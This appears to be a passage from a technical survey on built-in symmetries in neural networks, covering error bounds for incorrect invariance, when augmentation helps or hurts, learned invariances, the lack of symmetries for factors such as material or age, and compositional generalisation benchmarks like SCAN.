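Whether a symmetry is correct, incorrect or extrinsic depends on the input as well as the transformation. *Correct, Incorrect and Extrinsic Equivariance*, a shorter account of this work, gives the example of a 2, which is still a 2 after a half turn but becomes a 5 when flipped top to bottom. A 3 is still a 3 after the same flip, but after a half turn it doesn't look like any digit.

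### An invariant classifier can only be right about the majority

The exact guarantee for unseen transformations holds only if the imposed symmetry is correct for the task. If it is incorrect, the model's error has a lower bound that we can calculate before training.

An invariant classifier gives the same label to every input in an orbit. Its errors there are all the inputs whose correct label is a different one, so it does best by choosing the label that covers the largest share of the data in the orbit. Write p(O) for the share of all data that falls in the orbit O, and m(O) for the share that falls in O and has its majority label. Then

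error ≥ Σ [p(O) − m(O)], summed over all orbits.

Suppose an orbit consists of a printed 6 and the 9 that it becomes after a half turn, and 70% of the data in this orbit are 6s. A classifier that answers "6" is wrong 30% of the time, and one that answers "9" is wrong 70% of the time. Guessing doesn't help. If the classifier answers "6" with probability q, its error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 1. If this orbit holds a tenth of all the data and every other orbit has a single label, the overall error is at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. More training data or a larger network can't reduce it. (The majority label need not cover half of the orbit. With three labels split 40, 30 and 30, at least 60% of the answers are wrong.)

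If all ten digits are equally common and an upside-down 9 looks identical to a 6, an invariant classifier gets at least half of the 6s and 9s wrong, which limits its accuracy to 90%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on printed digits with a network invariant to the quarter turns and reflections of a square. It scored 92.5%, slightly above the limit, probably because in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs a little from a 6. An ordinary network scored 96.6%. Handwritten 6s differ more from upside-down 9s, and the invariant network classified about 94% of the 6s and 95% of the 9s correctly. Its largest loss on handwriting was on 2s, where its accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 98.6% for the ordinary network, because a mirrored 2 can look like a 5.

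For a numerical output, the best single answer for an orbit is the mean of its correct values, and the mean squared error of that answer is their variance. If the correct value is 0 for 70% of the orbit's data and 10 for the rest, the best answer is 3 and the error is 0.7 × 3² + 0.3 × 7² = 21. If the output should rotate with the input, the same calculation applies after undoing the rotation on each correct output.

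The bound also applies to mixtures of tasks. In one of Wang, Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot either stacked a triangle on a cube, which works the same way in a mirror, or sorted objects by pushing the red one left and the yellow one right. A mirror-equivariant controller that pushes the red object left in one scene must push it right in the mirror image, so it can sort correctly at most half the time. If a share c of the tasks is stacking, the controller's overall success rate is at most 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to this limit.

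*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A wrong symmetry does not necessarily make a model overconfident. On the 70–30 orbit, a classifier that answers "6" with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though it misclassifies every 9.

### Inputs that never occur

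In the extrinsic case the bound is zero, because the other members of the orbit never appear with a conflicting label. The symmetry can still make the task easier or harder to learn.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2023) found a case where imposing an inexact symmetry helps. Their networks were given two pictures of three toy ducks and had to determine by which multiple of 45° the ducks had turned between them. Turning the ducks is equivalent to rotating the picture only when the camera is directly above them. With a tilted camera, a rotated picture shows a view that the camera never produces. The rotation-equivariant network still did better than an ordinary one of similar size, especially with little training data. Adding rotated pictures to the ordinary network's training data nearly closed the gap. Rotating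 the picture only roughly approximates rotating the ducks, but it was apparently close enough to help the networks learn the real symmetry.

One variant of the task made the symmetry incorrect. The right answer changed sign whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, so turning both pictures could change the answer. Turns of 0° and 180° are unaffected, because reversing them gives the same turn. For the other six of the eight possible turns, the rotated copies of each pair of pictures split evenly between two answers. A network with the symmetry built in can therefore score at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. The ordinary network did best on this variant, and training it on rotated pictures made it worse.

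Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found that imposing an extrinsic symmetry can hurt. They coloured each half of the sorting robot's workspace with one of ten numbered shades of grey, always odd-numbered on the left and even-numbered on the right. A mirrored picture therefore never occurred, and the shades gave the mirror-equivariant controller enough information to sort perfectly. It still succeeded only 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary controller, which could use left and right directly.

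For example, let (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) belong to class A, and (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) to class B. The sign of the third coordinate gives the class. A linear classifier that is invariant to flipping this sign has to ignore the third coordinate, and no straight line separates the classes using the other two, so it gets at most three points right. A more flexible invariant classifier could get all four, but it would have to learn a harder rule. Imposing a symmetry removes the information about where in its orbit an input lies, and in this example that information was the easiest way to tell the classes apart.

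### Checking whether augmentation will hurt

Augmentation removes the same clue. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests for whether losing it matters in a particular dataset.

The first test measures how strongly the data favour some orientations. It applies random transformations to half of the examples and trains a small classifier to tell which ones were transformed. If all orientations are equally common, no classifier can do better than 50%. If every example is upright and the transformations are quarter turns, the best possible score is 87.5%, because a quarter of the "transformed" examples are turned by 0°. The classifier scored 86.9% on MNIST digits. With arbitrary 3D rotations, it scored 93.9% on the objects in ModelNet40 and 98.3% on QM9, a dataset of small molecules that were aligned by the software used to create it.

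Lawrence and colleagues then compared ordinary networks trained with and without random rotations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | MNIST, original | MNIST, rotated | ModelNet40, original | ModelNet40, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rotations | 98.8 | 40.7 | 78.1 | 16.9 |
| With rotations | 97.6 | 97.6 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

Rotation augmentation lowered accuracy on aligned ModelNet40 objects by 16 percentage points, even though rotating a chair doesn't change its label. On rotated objects, it raised accuracy by 45 points. Whether an augmentation is harmful therefore depends on the test inputs. Rotations are needed if objects may appear in any orientation, but should be left out if all objects are expected to be aligned.

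The molecules were just as strongly aligned, but augmentation mostly helped or made little difference for them, even on the original test data. It roughly halved the error for one property, the direction and strength of a molecule's dipole. So the first test alone isn't enough to predict the outcome.

The second test measures how well orientation alone predicts the label. An untrained equivariant network extracts an orientation from each input, and a model is trained to predict the label from only that orientation. On ModelNet40 this gave 12.5% accuracy, against 8.9% when the objects were first randomly rotated, a ratio of 1.41. For the QM9 properties tested, the corresponding ratio of errors was at most 1.05. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated molecules so that their dipoles lay along one axis, the ratio rose to 3.54, and an ordinary network without augmentation then beat an equivariant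 one. They haven't established a threshold above which augmentation starts to hurt.

Their explanation for the molecule results is that small groups of atoms occur in many orientations even when whole molecules are aligned. The first test scored only 65.9% on such fragments, so a network that handles rotated fragments consistently may benefit on every molecule. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

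Lawrence and colleagues also proved, for a simple regression model with more features than examples, that augmentation can increase the error even when the true answer is exactly invariant. This happens when features that change under the transformation are strongly correlated with features that don't, because augmentation stops the model from using the features that change. With fewer features than examples and no penalty on the weights, augmentation always helped in their model.

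### Imposing every symmetry that the data don't contradict

These tests need someone to propose a symmetry first, and they don't determine how to handle orientations missing from the data. Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) proposed a rule for this in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*. The designer lists candidate groups, and the network must be invariant to all of them except those that the training data contradict.

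The rule assumes a causal model of how the data are generated. Each example starts as a hidden object in a standard form, such as an upright digit. Two kinds of transformation then act on it, possibly in alternation. The label depends on the hidden object and the first kind of transformation, but not on the second. The people who collect the data have no reason to vary the second kind, so the training set may show only one setting of it. Mouli and Ribeiro therefore treat missing variation as evidence that a transformation is irrelevant to the label.

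This premise can be false. If a training set of digits contains no 9s, nothing in it contradicts invariance to 180-degree rotation, so the rule would impose that invariance. The network would then classify a 9 as a 6.

### Ordinary and counterfactual invariance

The causal model also shows that ordinary invariance may be too weak. It requires a feature to stay the same when someone transforms the finished input, whereas counterfactual invariance requires that the feature would have been the same if the example had been made with different irrelevant transformations and everything else unchanged.

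Mouli and Ribeiro illustrate the difference with pictures of a rod. Suppose the picture is five by five pixels, and the rod is three bright pixels in the middle column. A quarter turn changes the label from "upright" to "flat", but a sideways shift, with wraparound at the edges, leaves it the same. One possible feature is the number of bright pixels in the middle row, which is 1 for the upright rod and 3 for the flat one. Shifting either picture sideways doesn't change this number, so the feature is invariant to shifts in the ordinary sense.

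If we shift the upright rod one place to the right *before* turning it anticlockwise, it ends up flat but one row above the middle, and the feature is 0. A classifier that calls anything below 2 "upright" gets this picture wrong, even though the only change is an irrelevant shift.

This happens because a sideways shift followed by a quarter turn equals a quarter turn followed by a vertical shift, and the feature isn't invariant to vertical shifts. Mouli and Ribeiro proved that the problem can't arise if the irrelevant transformations form a *normal subgroup* of the combined group of all transformations, meaning that ghg⁻¹ is irrelevant for every irrelevant h and every g in the combined group. Sideways shifts fail this condition because turning back, shifting sideways and turning again produces a vertical shift. The set of all shifts, including vertical ones, meets it.

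The proof takes one line. Write h′ for ghg⁻¹, so that gh = h′g. If f is invariant to the irrelevant transformations, then

f(ghx) = f(h′gx) = f(gx).

An irrelevant shift made before the turn is then no different from one made afterwards, and ordinary invariance is enough.

### How well the rule works

To apply the rule, Mouli and Ribeiro sort the possible weights of a filter by which groups of transformations leave them unchanged. A filter of three by three pixels with three colour channels has 27 weights, which can be rewritten as 3 patterns invariant to both quarter turns and swaps of the colour channels, 6 invariant only to turns, 6 only to swaps, and 12 to neither. A penalty pushes training towards the most invariant patterns, so the network uses the others only when they clearly improve its fit.

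The experiment used MNIST digits and three candidate groups: quarter turns, a vertical flip and colour swaps. The network had to identify the digit and any relevant transformation, such as which colour swap had been applied. The irrelevant transformations appeared only in the test images. The table gives the accuracy in percent for all ten digits.

| Irrelevant transformations | Ordinary network | Invariant to all three | Penalty method |
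|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 15.6 | 90.9 |
| Colour | 4.5 | 47.6 | 88.7 |
| Turns and flip | 25.9 | 44.4 | 62.7 |
| All three | 11.3 | 68.5 | 65.0 |

The ordinary network did well only when no transformation was irrelevant, and the fully invariant network did best only when all of them were. The penalty method was at or near the top in every row. Its scores fell to 63% and 65% when it had to ignore rotations and flips, which make some digits look alike. With only 3s and 4s, it scored 94% to 96% in all four cases.

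Mouli and Ribeiro's method had less even results on number sequences, although they describe its accuracy as high across all tasks. In the sequence tasks, the irrelevant transformations swapped certain positions. The method scored 71.9% in one task (with a 95% margin of ±27 points), against less than 1% for the alternatives, but only 42.1% in another.

### The candidates still have to come from somewhere

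The method chooses from a list of symmetries, so it can't discover one that isn't on the list. Later work has made the choice more efficient, but someone still has to supply the list.

In *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026) assume that the true symmetries form an unknown subgroup of a large finite group. Their algorithm draws random transformations from the large group, checks them against data and keeps those that pass. If the true subgroup contains at least a quarter of the large group, each draw has at least a one-in-four chance of landing in it. For regression with a finite number of features, they proved that the algorithm recovers the subgroup with high probability in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, and that the method needs essentially no more data than if the subgroup were known. But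 the large group must be given, and in the basic setting the inputs are drawn uniformly from the whole space. Such data already include every orientation, unlike the data Mouli and Ribeiro's rule is meant for.

Ordinary training doesn't favour symmetry, because a constraint can only make the training examples harder to fit. Portilheiro (2022), in *A tradeoff between universality of equivariant models and learnability of symmetries*, calls this a recurring problem for methods that learn symmetries and mentions Mouli and Ribeiro's rule as one response. He also points out that a single function may have accidental symmetries that other functions from the same field lack. He proved that, under certain conditions on the architecture, no method can learn both the group and every function equivariant to it. Group-convolutional networks avoid this obstacle under natural conditions.

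### A world that is only partly symmetric

Real symmetries often hold only approximately. Hongbo Wang, whose world models earlier learned from a quarter of the orientations, also measured the effect of gradually breaking the symmetry. In simulations of 3D point clouds, Wang added a force that squeezes each object along one fixed direction in the room, regardless of the object's orientation, and increased the force's strength g from 0 to 0.8. An equivariant model can't represent this force because the force singles out a direction.

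Both models trained on 32 to 512 examples with orientations from 0° to 90°, and Wang then tested them at all orientations. The test needed newly simulated examples because rotating a recording does not produce a correct example in a world with a preferred direction. The table gives the relative error, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

| Strength g | Training examples | Equivariant | Ordinary |
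|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.796 | 1.700 |
| 0 | 512 | 0.438 | 2.252 |
| 0.8 | 256 | 0.772 | 0.797 |
| 0.8 | 512 | 0.836 | 0.943 |

The equivariant model had the lower error in 24 of the 25 combinations of strength and training size. In the other (g = 0.8 with 256 examples), the ordinary network was slightly ahead after five runs and slightly behind after ten, so Wang calls it a near-tie. None of the 25 differences is individually statistically significant, because five runs are too few, but their direction is consistent. At g = 0.8 neither model is much better than predicting no change, so a lower error there means little. The ordinary network improved as g grew because the added force follows the same rule at every orientation, so the network can learn it without examples of other orientations.

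On the training orientations, the ordinary network was again more accurate than the equivariant model at every value of g. With 512 examples, its error was 0.21 to 0.29 lower. The broken symmetry explains little of this gap, which was 0.21 at g = 0, where the symmetry is exact, and 0.24 at g = 0.8. Over all orientations, breaking the symmetry nearly doubled the equivariant model's error with 512 examples, from 0.438 to 0.836, but the ordinary network was never clearly more accurate.

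A compromise is to add an ordinary network to the equivariant one and penalise its contribution. In a separate test on a simpler version of the task, the loosest such model fitted the strongest symmetry break 431 times better than the strictly equivariant one in 3D. But the looser the model was, the more its error grew from trained to unseen orientations. In 3D, the strict model's error was at most 1.5 times as high at unseen orientations as at trained ones, while a fully unconstrained network's was 52 to 71 times as high.

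If the symmetry fails only in certain places, such as near an obstacle, dropping it there may be enough. Chang and colleagues train two predictors of a robot's next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. The robot learns without the symmetry where the two predictors disagree unusually strongly, and with it everywhere else. In simulated control tasks, this did better than imposing the symmetry everywhere and than methods that loosen it everywhere.

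## Why is there no general symmetry for factors such as shape, material or age?

Designers choose built-in symmetries from a short list that includes shifts, rotations, reflections, changes of size and reorderings. Pictures also differ in the shape, material or age of what they show, and nothing on that list turns metal into rubber or a young face into an old one. In 2021, Schott and colleagues tested how well networks handle many factors at once when training leaves out some values or combinations, and every kind of network they tested had trouble.

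### Reading factor values from pictures

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models to predict the value of every factor from an image. They used 17 approaches, including ordinary and rotation-equivariant convolutional networks, networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and methods that try to separate the factors with few or no labels. The images came from four collections: dSprites, Shapes3D (coloured solids in a simple room), MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robot arm) and CelebGlow (artificial faces that vary in age, hair colour and smile). They trained the models on roughly 30% of each collection.

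The arm in MPI3D moves along two axes with 40 settings each. For the test of held-out combinations, training included only photographs in which at least one axis was at one of its first six settings. Every setting of each axis therefore occurred in training, but only 444 of the 1,600 pairs did. In the table of MPI3D scores, a perfect model scores 100, a model that always predicts the average scores about 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

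| Network | Random test images | Held-out combinations | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| Rotation-equivariant, small | 95.3 | 23.6 | 12.3 | −44.3 |
| Rotation-equivariant, large | 99.9 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 99.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |

No approach scored above 49 on the held-out combinations. The four methods for separating factors scored between −17 and 11, although the idea behind them is that separate factors should be easy to recombine.

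The large rotation-equivariant network has as many parameters as the ordinary one, and it did better on held-out combinations and interpolation. But its guarantee doesn't apply to MPI3D, because none of the dataset's seven factors is a rotation of the flat photograph. Orientation is a factor in *dSprites*, yet the same network scored only 33.7 on random test images and −8.6 on held-out combinations, compared with 82.3 and 33.1 for the ordinary network. A symmetry for one factor doesn't help a network predict the others. In a version of *dSprites* without ambiguous orientations, Schott and colleagues traced the rotation-equivariant model's errors on random test images to its poor predictions of the figures' positions.

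When a factor value was outside the training range, the models usually predicted a value closer to the training average than the correct one. Schott and colleagues measured this by dividing the prediction's distance from the average by the correct value's distance from it. If the average size in training is 10, the correct size is 25 and the model predicts 16, the ratio is 6/15 = 0.4. Most ratios were between 0 and 1. Models with different architectures made similar mistakes. They usually still predicted the other factors accurately, as long as only one factor was outside its range.

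Schott and colleagues then took the small network that some of the methods use as a last step and gave it the true factor values, sometimes with the signs reversed, instead of images. It scored at least 99.6 on every kind of test, including extrapolation. This task is easy, since the network only has to copy numbers or flip their signs, but the result shows that the last step was not the obstacle. The hard part is getting from pixels to factor values in a way that still works for new values and combinations.

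Shapes3D is an exception that fits this explanation. Most approaches scored above 97 on its held-out combinations. The floor, walls and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot in the image. In the robot-arm images, the network first has to find the object.

### What a guarantee needs

Built-in symmetry avoids the hard part for shifts and rotations, because these are rules about pixels that work whatever the picture shows. To get the same guarantee for another factor, a designer needs a map from inputs to inputs that meets four requirements:

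- A program can compute the new input from the old one without knowing the correct answer.
- The map changes the chosen factor and nothing else.
- The designer knows what the change does to the correct output.
- Starting from values in the training data, the map reaches the unseen ones.

The first two requirements can be written as an equation. Let R(a, b) be the picture of a scene in which the chosen factor has the value a and b stands for everything else. If a change g turns a into ga, the map T on pictures has to satisfy

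T(R(a, b)) = R(ga, b).

In words, editing the picture must give the same result as changing the scene and taking a new picture. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, call this intervention-augmentation equivariance. In their example, a classifier trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts may fail on a cow in a desert. Someone could take a cow to a desert and photograph it there, but randomly changing the colours of existing photographs is much easier and imitates part of the effect.

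Ilse and colleagues admit that the equation usually can't be checked in real applications. An edit might leave some features of the landscape unchanged, or alter features of the animal. Their method selects from ten standard edits, such as hue changes and rotations, choosing the one that makes it hardest for a classifier to identify a picture's source.

For some factors, no map T can satisfy the equation. Suppose two different scenes produce the same picture x but would look different from each other after the factor changes. T(x) is a single picture, so it can be correct for at most one of them.

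### From shifting an image to ageing a face

Shifting an image meets all four requirements, except at the edges. The rule moves each pixel by the same amount. The object's name stays the same, its coordinates change by the size of the shift, and repeated shifts reach every position.

No function from photographs to photographs can correctly turn every solid object, because a single photograph doesn't show the whole object. A mug with its handle hidden at the back can look exactly like a cup without a handle, but after a half turn, a photograph of the mug shows the handle. If the input is instead a point cloud that covers the whole surface, a program can turn the object exactly, which is why the equivariant classifiers for point clouds have a guarantee. Schott and colleagues suggest that one reason for the low scores on MPI3D is that a network has to infer the hidden parts of objects.

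Changing metal to rubber has the same problem and adds another. A polished metal ball reflects the room, while a rubber ball shows its own colour, so a photograph of the metal ball doesn't determine what colour the rubber one should be. Changing rubber to metal would require reflections of things behind the camera, which the photograph doesn't include. A graphics program with a full description of the scene can make either change easily by replacing one entry and drawing the picture again. To use that rule on a photograph, someone would first have to recover the object's shape, its material and the lighting from the pixels, which is the hard step the map was supposed to avoid.

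How a material affects the correct output also depends on the task. A rubber spoon is still a spoon, so a network that names objects should give the same answer. But for a network that predicts how high a dropped object bounces, the designer would need to know how rubber changes the bounce. If training includes no rubber, the map itself has to contain information about what rubber looks like.

A photograph of a face doesn't determine how that person will look in 40 years. Twins who look the same at 20 may look quite different at 60 if only one of them smokes. It also isn't clear what it means to change only a face's age. CelebGlow treats age and hair colour as separate factors, so its faces can get older without going grey, but real ageing often changes both.

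Ageing also goes in one direction. Ten years followed by five make fifteen, so the steps combine, but no real step undoes them, and without inverses they don't form a group. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, extended the equivariance equation to irreversible changes like this. If an equivariant network predicts hair colour correctly for a young face, it is then guaranteed to predict it correctly for the same face when older. The reverse doesn't always hold. Brown and black hair both turn grey, so correctly predicting grey for the older face doesn't determine whether the network predicts the earlier colour correctly.

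### Labels always form a group

The values of any factor can be permuted, and these permutations form a group. Three materials, for example, can be permuted in 3! = 6 ways, one of which replaces metal with rubber, rubber with glass and glass with metal. Permutations of material act on a list of labels such as (metal, sphere, red) by changing the first entry, and permutations of shape and colour change the second and third. Together, they can turn any combination of labels into any other.

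Defining a group that acts on the factor labels doesn't specify how it changes the pixels. If the same group acted on pictures by a known rule, all the combinations of one scene's factors would belong to a single orbit, and an equivariant network that was right about one combination would be right about all of them.

In the earlier example, we train on the red square, the blue square and the red circle, and hold out the blue circle. We could define the swap of red and blue by finding a picture's labels, exchanging the colours and looking up the picture with the new labels. This exchanges the two squares, but for the red circle it requires a picture of the blue circle, which we don't have. The group axioms don't help us find the right picture. If we paired the red circle with a picture of a green star, doing the swap twice would still restore every picture, as the axioms require.

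For flat drawings on a black background, one can turn red shapes blue without such a table by exchanging the red and blue brightness of every pixel. The rule is the same for squares and circles, so it also produces the missing picture. Similar rules exist for words, where one word can replace another, and for additive representations, where one can subtract the vector for one value and add the vector for another. Nobody has a comparable rule that turns the pixels of any metal object into those of a rubber one.

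### The view that factors are symmetries

Higgins and colleagues argue that symmetries are the right way to define factors. They point to physics, where researchers have used symmetries to predict things nobody had observed. In 1962, Murray Gell-Mann used the symmetries of known particles to predict a missing one, the Ω⁻, and experimenters found it two years later.

They propose that a good representation should mirror the symmetries of the world. Let w be the state of the world. A camera turns w into a picture, and a network turns the picture into a list of numbers, which we can call f(w). They call the representation *disentangled* if

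f(gw) = r(g)f(w)

and the list also splits into parts so that each kind of change affects only its own part. In their grid world, columns, rows and hues all wrap around, so each factor can be a point on its own circle. With N columns, a step to the right moves the first point by 1/N of a full turn and leaves the other two where they are.

With such a representation, an unseen combination would just be a new arrangement of familiar parts. The representation would resemble the true factor values that the small network handled so well in the experiment by Schott and colleagues. But g acts on the state of the world, and a network receives only pictures. Higgins and colleagues recognise that two states can look alike because one object hides another, and suggest that an agent can often tell them apart by moving around. They define the representation but leave open how to learn it.

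They also assume that someone has already chosen the right factors. The same group can sometimes be divided differently, so that each part mixes position with colour. Other groups can't be divided as one might expect. For example, the result of rotations about three perpendicular axes depends on the order of the turns, so no disentangled representation has a separate part for each axis.

### Why still pictures are not enough

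Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) proved in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* that unordered still pictures can't determine how a symmetry acts. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and pressing a button changes its colour. The button might cycle through the colours in the order red, green, blue or red, blue, green. Both orders can produce the same set of pictures, so telling them apart requires pictures from before and after the button is pressed.

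In their experiments, a disc moved around a plane that wraps around at its edges. A network trained on still pictures learned the disc's position but not the effect of each move. The researchers wanted every move to be a multiplication by a matrix. This requires representing the position with at least four numbers, two for each direction, because each direction wraps into a circle. A network trained on still pictures used only two numbers even when it had four available. A network trained on sequences of picture, move and next picture learned a four-number representation and a matrix for each move.

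A learner may not need to be told which transformation occurred. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) presents a method that only needs to be told that the same transformation was applied to a collection of examples. Given enough variety in the data, it recovers a representation in which the transformations are linear.

For material, such data could consist of photographs of spoons and balls in both metal and rubber, which would supply the missing map for those objects. If the training data show teapots only in metal, a rubber teapot is still a held-out combination, and the learned map would have to work on teapots without any pairs of them in the training data. A similar question arises for the latent operators of Dinh and Deny outside their training range. Researchers can collect pairs for more kinds of object, but the group equation doesn't guarantee that a map learned from some kinds is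 right for another.

### Why separate parts cause jumps

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, raised an objection that applies even when the group and its action are fully known. For example, an image of three pixels arranged in a ring can be transformed by shifts. The image (1, 0, 0) has three shifted versions, so the part of the representation that encodes position needs three different values. It should use the same three values for other images, because otherwise it would encode more than position. But the black image (0, 0, 0) has only one version, so a function can give it only one value.

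Leaving out the black image doesn't solve the problem. The images (0.001, 0, 0) and (0, 0.001, 0) are almost identical, yet their position codes must be as far apart as those of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The encoder's output therefore has to jump near the black image, but neural networks normally compute continuous functions. The same problem occurs near any image that a transformation leaves unchanged, such as an equilateral triangle under a 120° turn or a grey object under a change of hue.

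Bouchacourt and colleagues proved that when the transformations form a finite group, no continuous encoder can separate the two kinds of information for all images. They also looked for this problem in trained networks. One network was given the angle of each rotation and had to reconstruct rotated versions of 2,000 simple shapes, with rotation allowed to change only two numbers in its internal code. For many shapes, it drew a different, more typical shape.

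Their solution lets each transformation change the whole code. This preserves equivariance, and for shifts and rotations in the plane even a linear encoder is enough. So the objection rules out giving each factor a separate part of the code, but it doesn't rule out equivariance. The solution doesn't supply an action for material or age, because the researchers chose how the code changes to fit groups they already knew. They also note that rotating a 3D object isn't an invertible operation on its 2D image, so their theory doesn't cover it.

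### Can an image generator supply the map?

An image generator can change a picture in ways that nobody has a formula for. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) used an early generator, BigGAN, to make altered pictures. Adding these to the training data improved a classifier's accuracy on ObjectNet, a test set designed to control for common biases in photographs.

A generator can even provide an exact group action on pictures. Schott and colleagues made the CelebGlow faces with Glow, a generator that also runs in reverse, so every picture x has a code G⁻¹(x), and G turns the code back into the picture. One direction v in the space of codes corresponds to age. To change a face by an amount t, we can compute

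T(x) = G(G⁻¹(x) + tv).

A change by s followed by a change by t is the same as a change by s + t, and a change by −t undoes a change by t. These changes therefore form a group, but that doesn't guarantee that the result is the same person at a different age, which depends on what Glow learned from photographs of faces. The researchers inspected the results by eye to check that the faces changed noticeably and still looked realistic.

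Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, used generators for canonicalisation. Their method, FoCal, handles an object seen from an unusual angle in three steps:

1. A generator called TRELLIS builds a 3D object from the single picture and draws it from viewpoints 30° apart.
2. Two pretrained models rate how typical each view is. CLIP compares it with known categories, and the image generator Stable Diffusion tries to identify noise that has been added to it, which works better for typical pictures.
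3. The classifier receives the most typical view.

On computer-designed objects, this raised accuracy at the worst viewpoints from 12% to 62%. The starting figure is low partly because the researchers ranked viewpoints by how badly the classifier did on them. Still, the gain shows that the generator often produced a recognisable view from a poor one. FoCal also helped with video frames of real objects and with changes in colour and contrast. In a test on pairs of day and night street scenes, CLIP rated the daytime version higher 91% of the time. The test measured only this choice, not whether it improved accuracy on a later task.

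FoCal is exactly invariant if the transformation is invertible, as with flat rotations by multiples of 45°. This doesn't hold for the mug, because a generator that starts from the back view has to either add a handle that isn't visible or leave it out. Singhal and colleagues call the result for viewpoints approximate invariance. The answer can also be wrong if none of the candidates resembles the classifier's training data. Singhal and colleagues leave open how to choose the transformations automatically.

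### Does the generator already have to handle the unseen combination?

What a generator must do depends on the direction of the edit. Suppose a classifier has trained on metal teapots but never on rubber ones. At test time, a generator could turn a rubber teapot into a metal one, a combination the classifier knows. It would still have to interpret the unfamiliar picture correctly and change only the material. To add rubber teapots to the training data, the generator would have to produce the unfamiliar combination.

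Generators can, within limits, produce combinations of factors that were missing from their training data. In one experiment, Sethi and colleagues had diffusion models draw shapes in colours that had not been paired with them in training. When each shape had appeared in two colours on average, about 40% of the drawings were correct. With four colours, between 59% and 100% were correct, depending on the set-up, and with six or more, all were. Adding more images of the same combinations made no consistent difference. A generator can therefore produce a missing combination after training on enough similar ones, but it does so because its training data covers enough combinations, not because of a known symmetry.

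Training on more combinations didn't help with every pair of factors. For shape and number of objects, the networks trained on three quarters of the combinations but still drew the right shape for only 10% of the missing ones. In most of these pictures, the objects touched and merged. Changing one factor can also affect another. In a model with four factors, requesting a position outside the training range reduced shape accuracy from 100% to 32%, even though the requested shapes were familiar.

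Large pretrained generators have similar problems. Sethi and colleagues asked eight of them to draw simple figures. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) tested edits of faces and brain scans and found that existing text-based methods ignored attributes with continuous values and tended to alter attributes that should have stayed the same.

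*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) used an image generator to edit a collection of aerial pictures and make it more varied. The edits made the collection more balanced in season, type of scene and presence of vehicles, but almost doubled the imbalance in weather. The paper suggests that the generator may be unable to produce certain combinations. Some edits failed to turn sunny weather cloudy, and others changed the weather but also moved or recoloured the vehicles. If a picture with moved vehicles keeps its old labels, a detector trained on it learns from wrong positions.

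Checking the edits is difficult for the same reason as making them. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) used classifiers trained on all the combinations, including those held out from the generators, to decide whether generated pictures showed the requested factors. This is a sensible way to test a generator in the laboratory, but someone who has no pictures of a combination can't train such a classifier.

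*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) makes the problem easier by giving the generator one picture of the held-out combination and asking for more like it. Its test with faces uses 14 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or having a beard, which allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. The experiment uses 74 of these, 51 for training and 23 held out. One picture of each missing combination is much less than a full training set, but even one may be hard to find for most of the 16,384.

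A generator can still be useful without a guarantee. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) withheld 16 demographic groups from training, each defined by a combination of characteristics. For every group, the new generator produced images closer to real ones than an existing generator did. A version that handled the characteristics in a structured way did better on one set of withheld groups, and an unstructured version of the same size did better on the other. The differences were about as large as those between repeated training runs, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that the structure itself helped with unseen combinations.

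## Which unseen combinations of meanings can be guaranteed?

Words are easier to swap than materials in a picture, because a program can replace "walk" with "jump" in any sentence without interpreting the sentence. If the meaning changes in an equally simple way, an equivariant network that handles "walk twice" correctly also handles "jump twice", even if it never saw that phrase in training. Another approach works without a rule for changing the input, but it assumes that the network represents each input as a sum of vectors, one for each factor value.

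### Swapping verbs

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the SCAN task in 2018 to test whether networks can recombine familiar words. The network has to translate a command in simplified English into a sequence of actions. For example, "walk and jump twice" becomes WALK JUMP JUMP, and "jump left after walk" becomes WALK LTURN JUMP, where LTURN is a turn to the left. SCAN divides its commands into training and test sets in several ways, including these four:

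- **Simple:** the test commands are a random selection.
- **Add Jump:** training includes "jump" only as a command by itself, and the test combines it with other words, as in "jump twice".
- **Around Right:** training includes "around left" but never "around right".
- **Length:** the test commands require longer action sequences than any in training.

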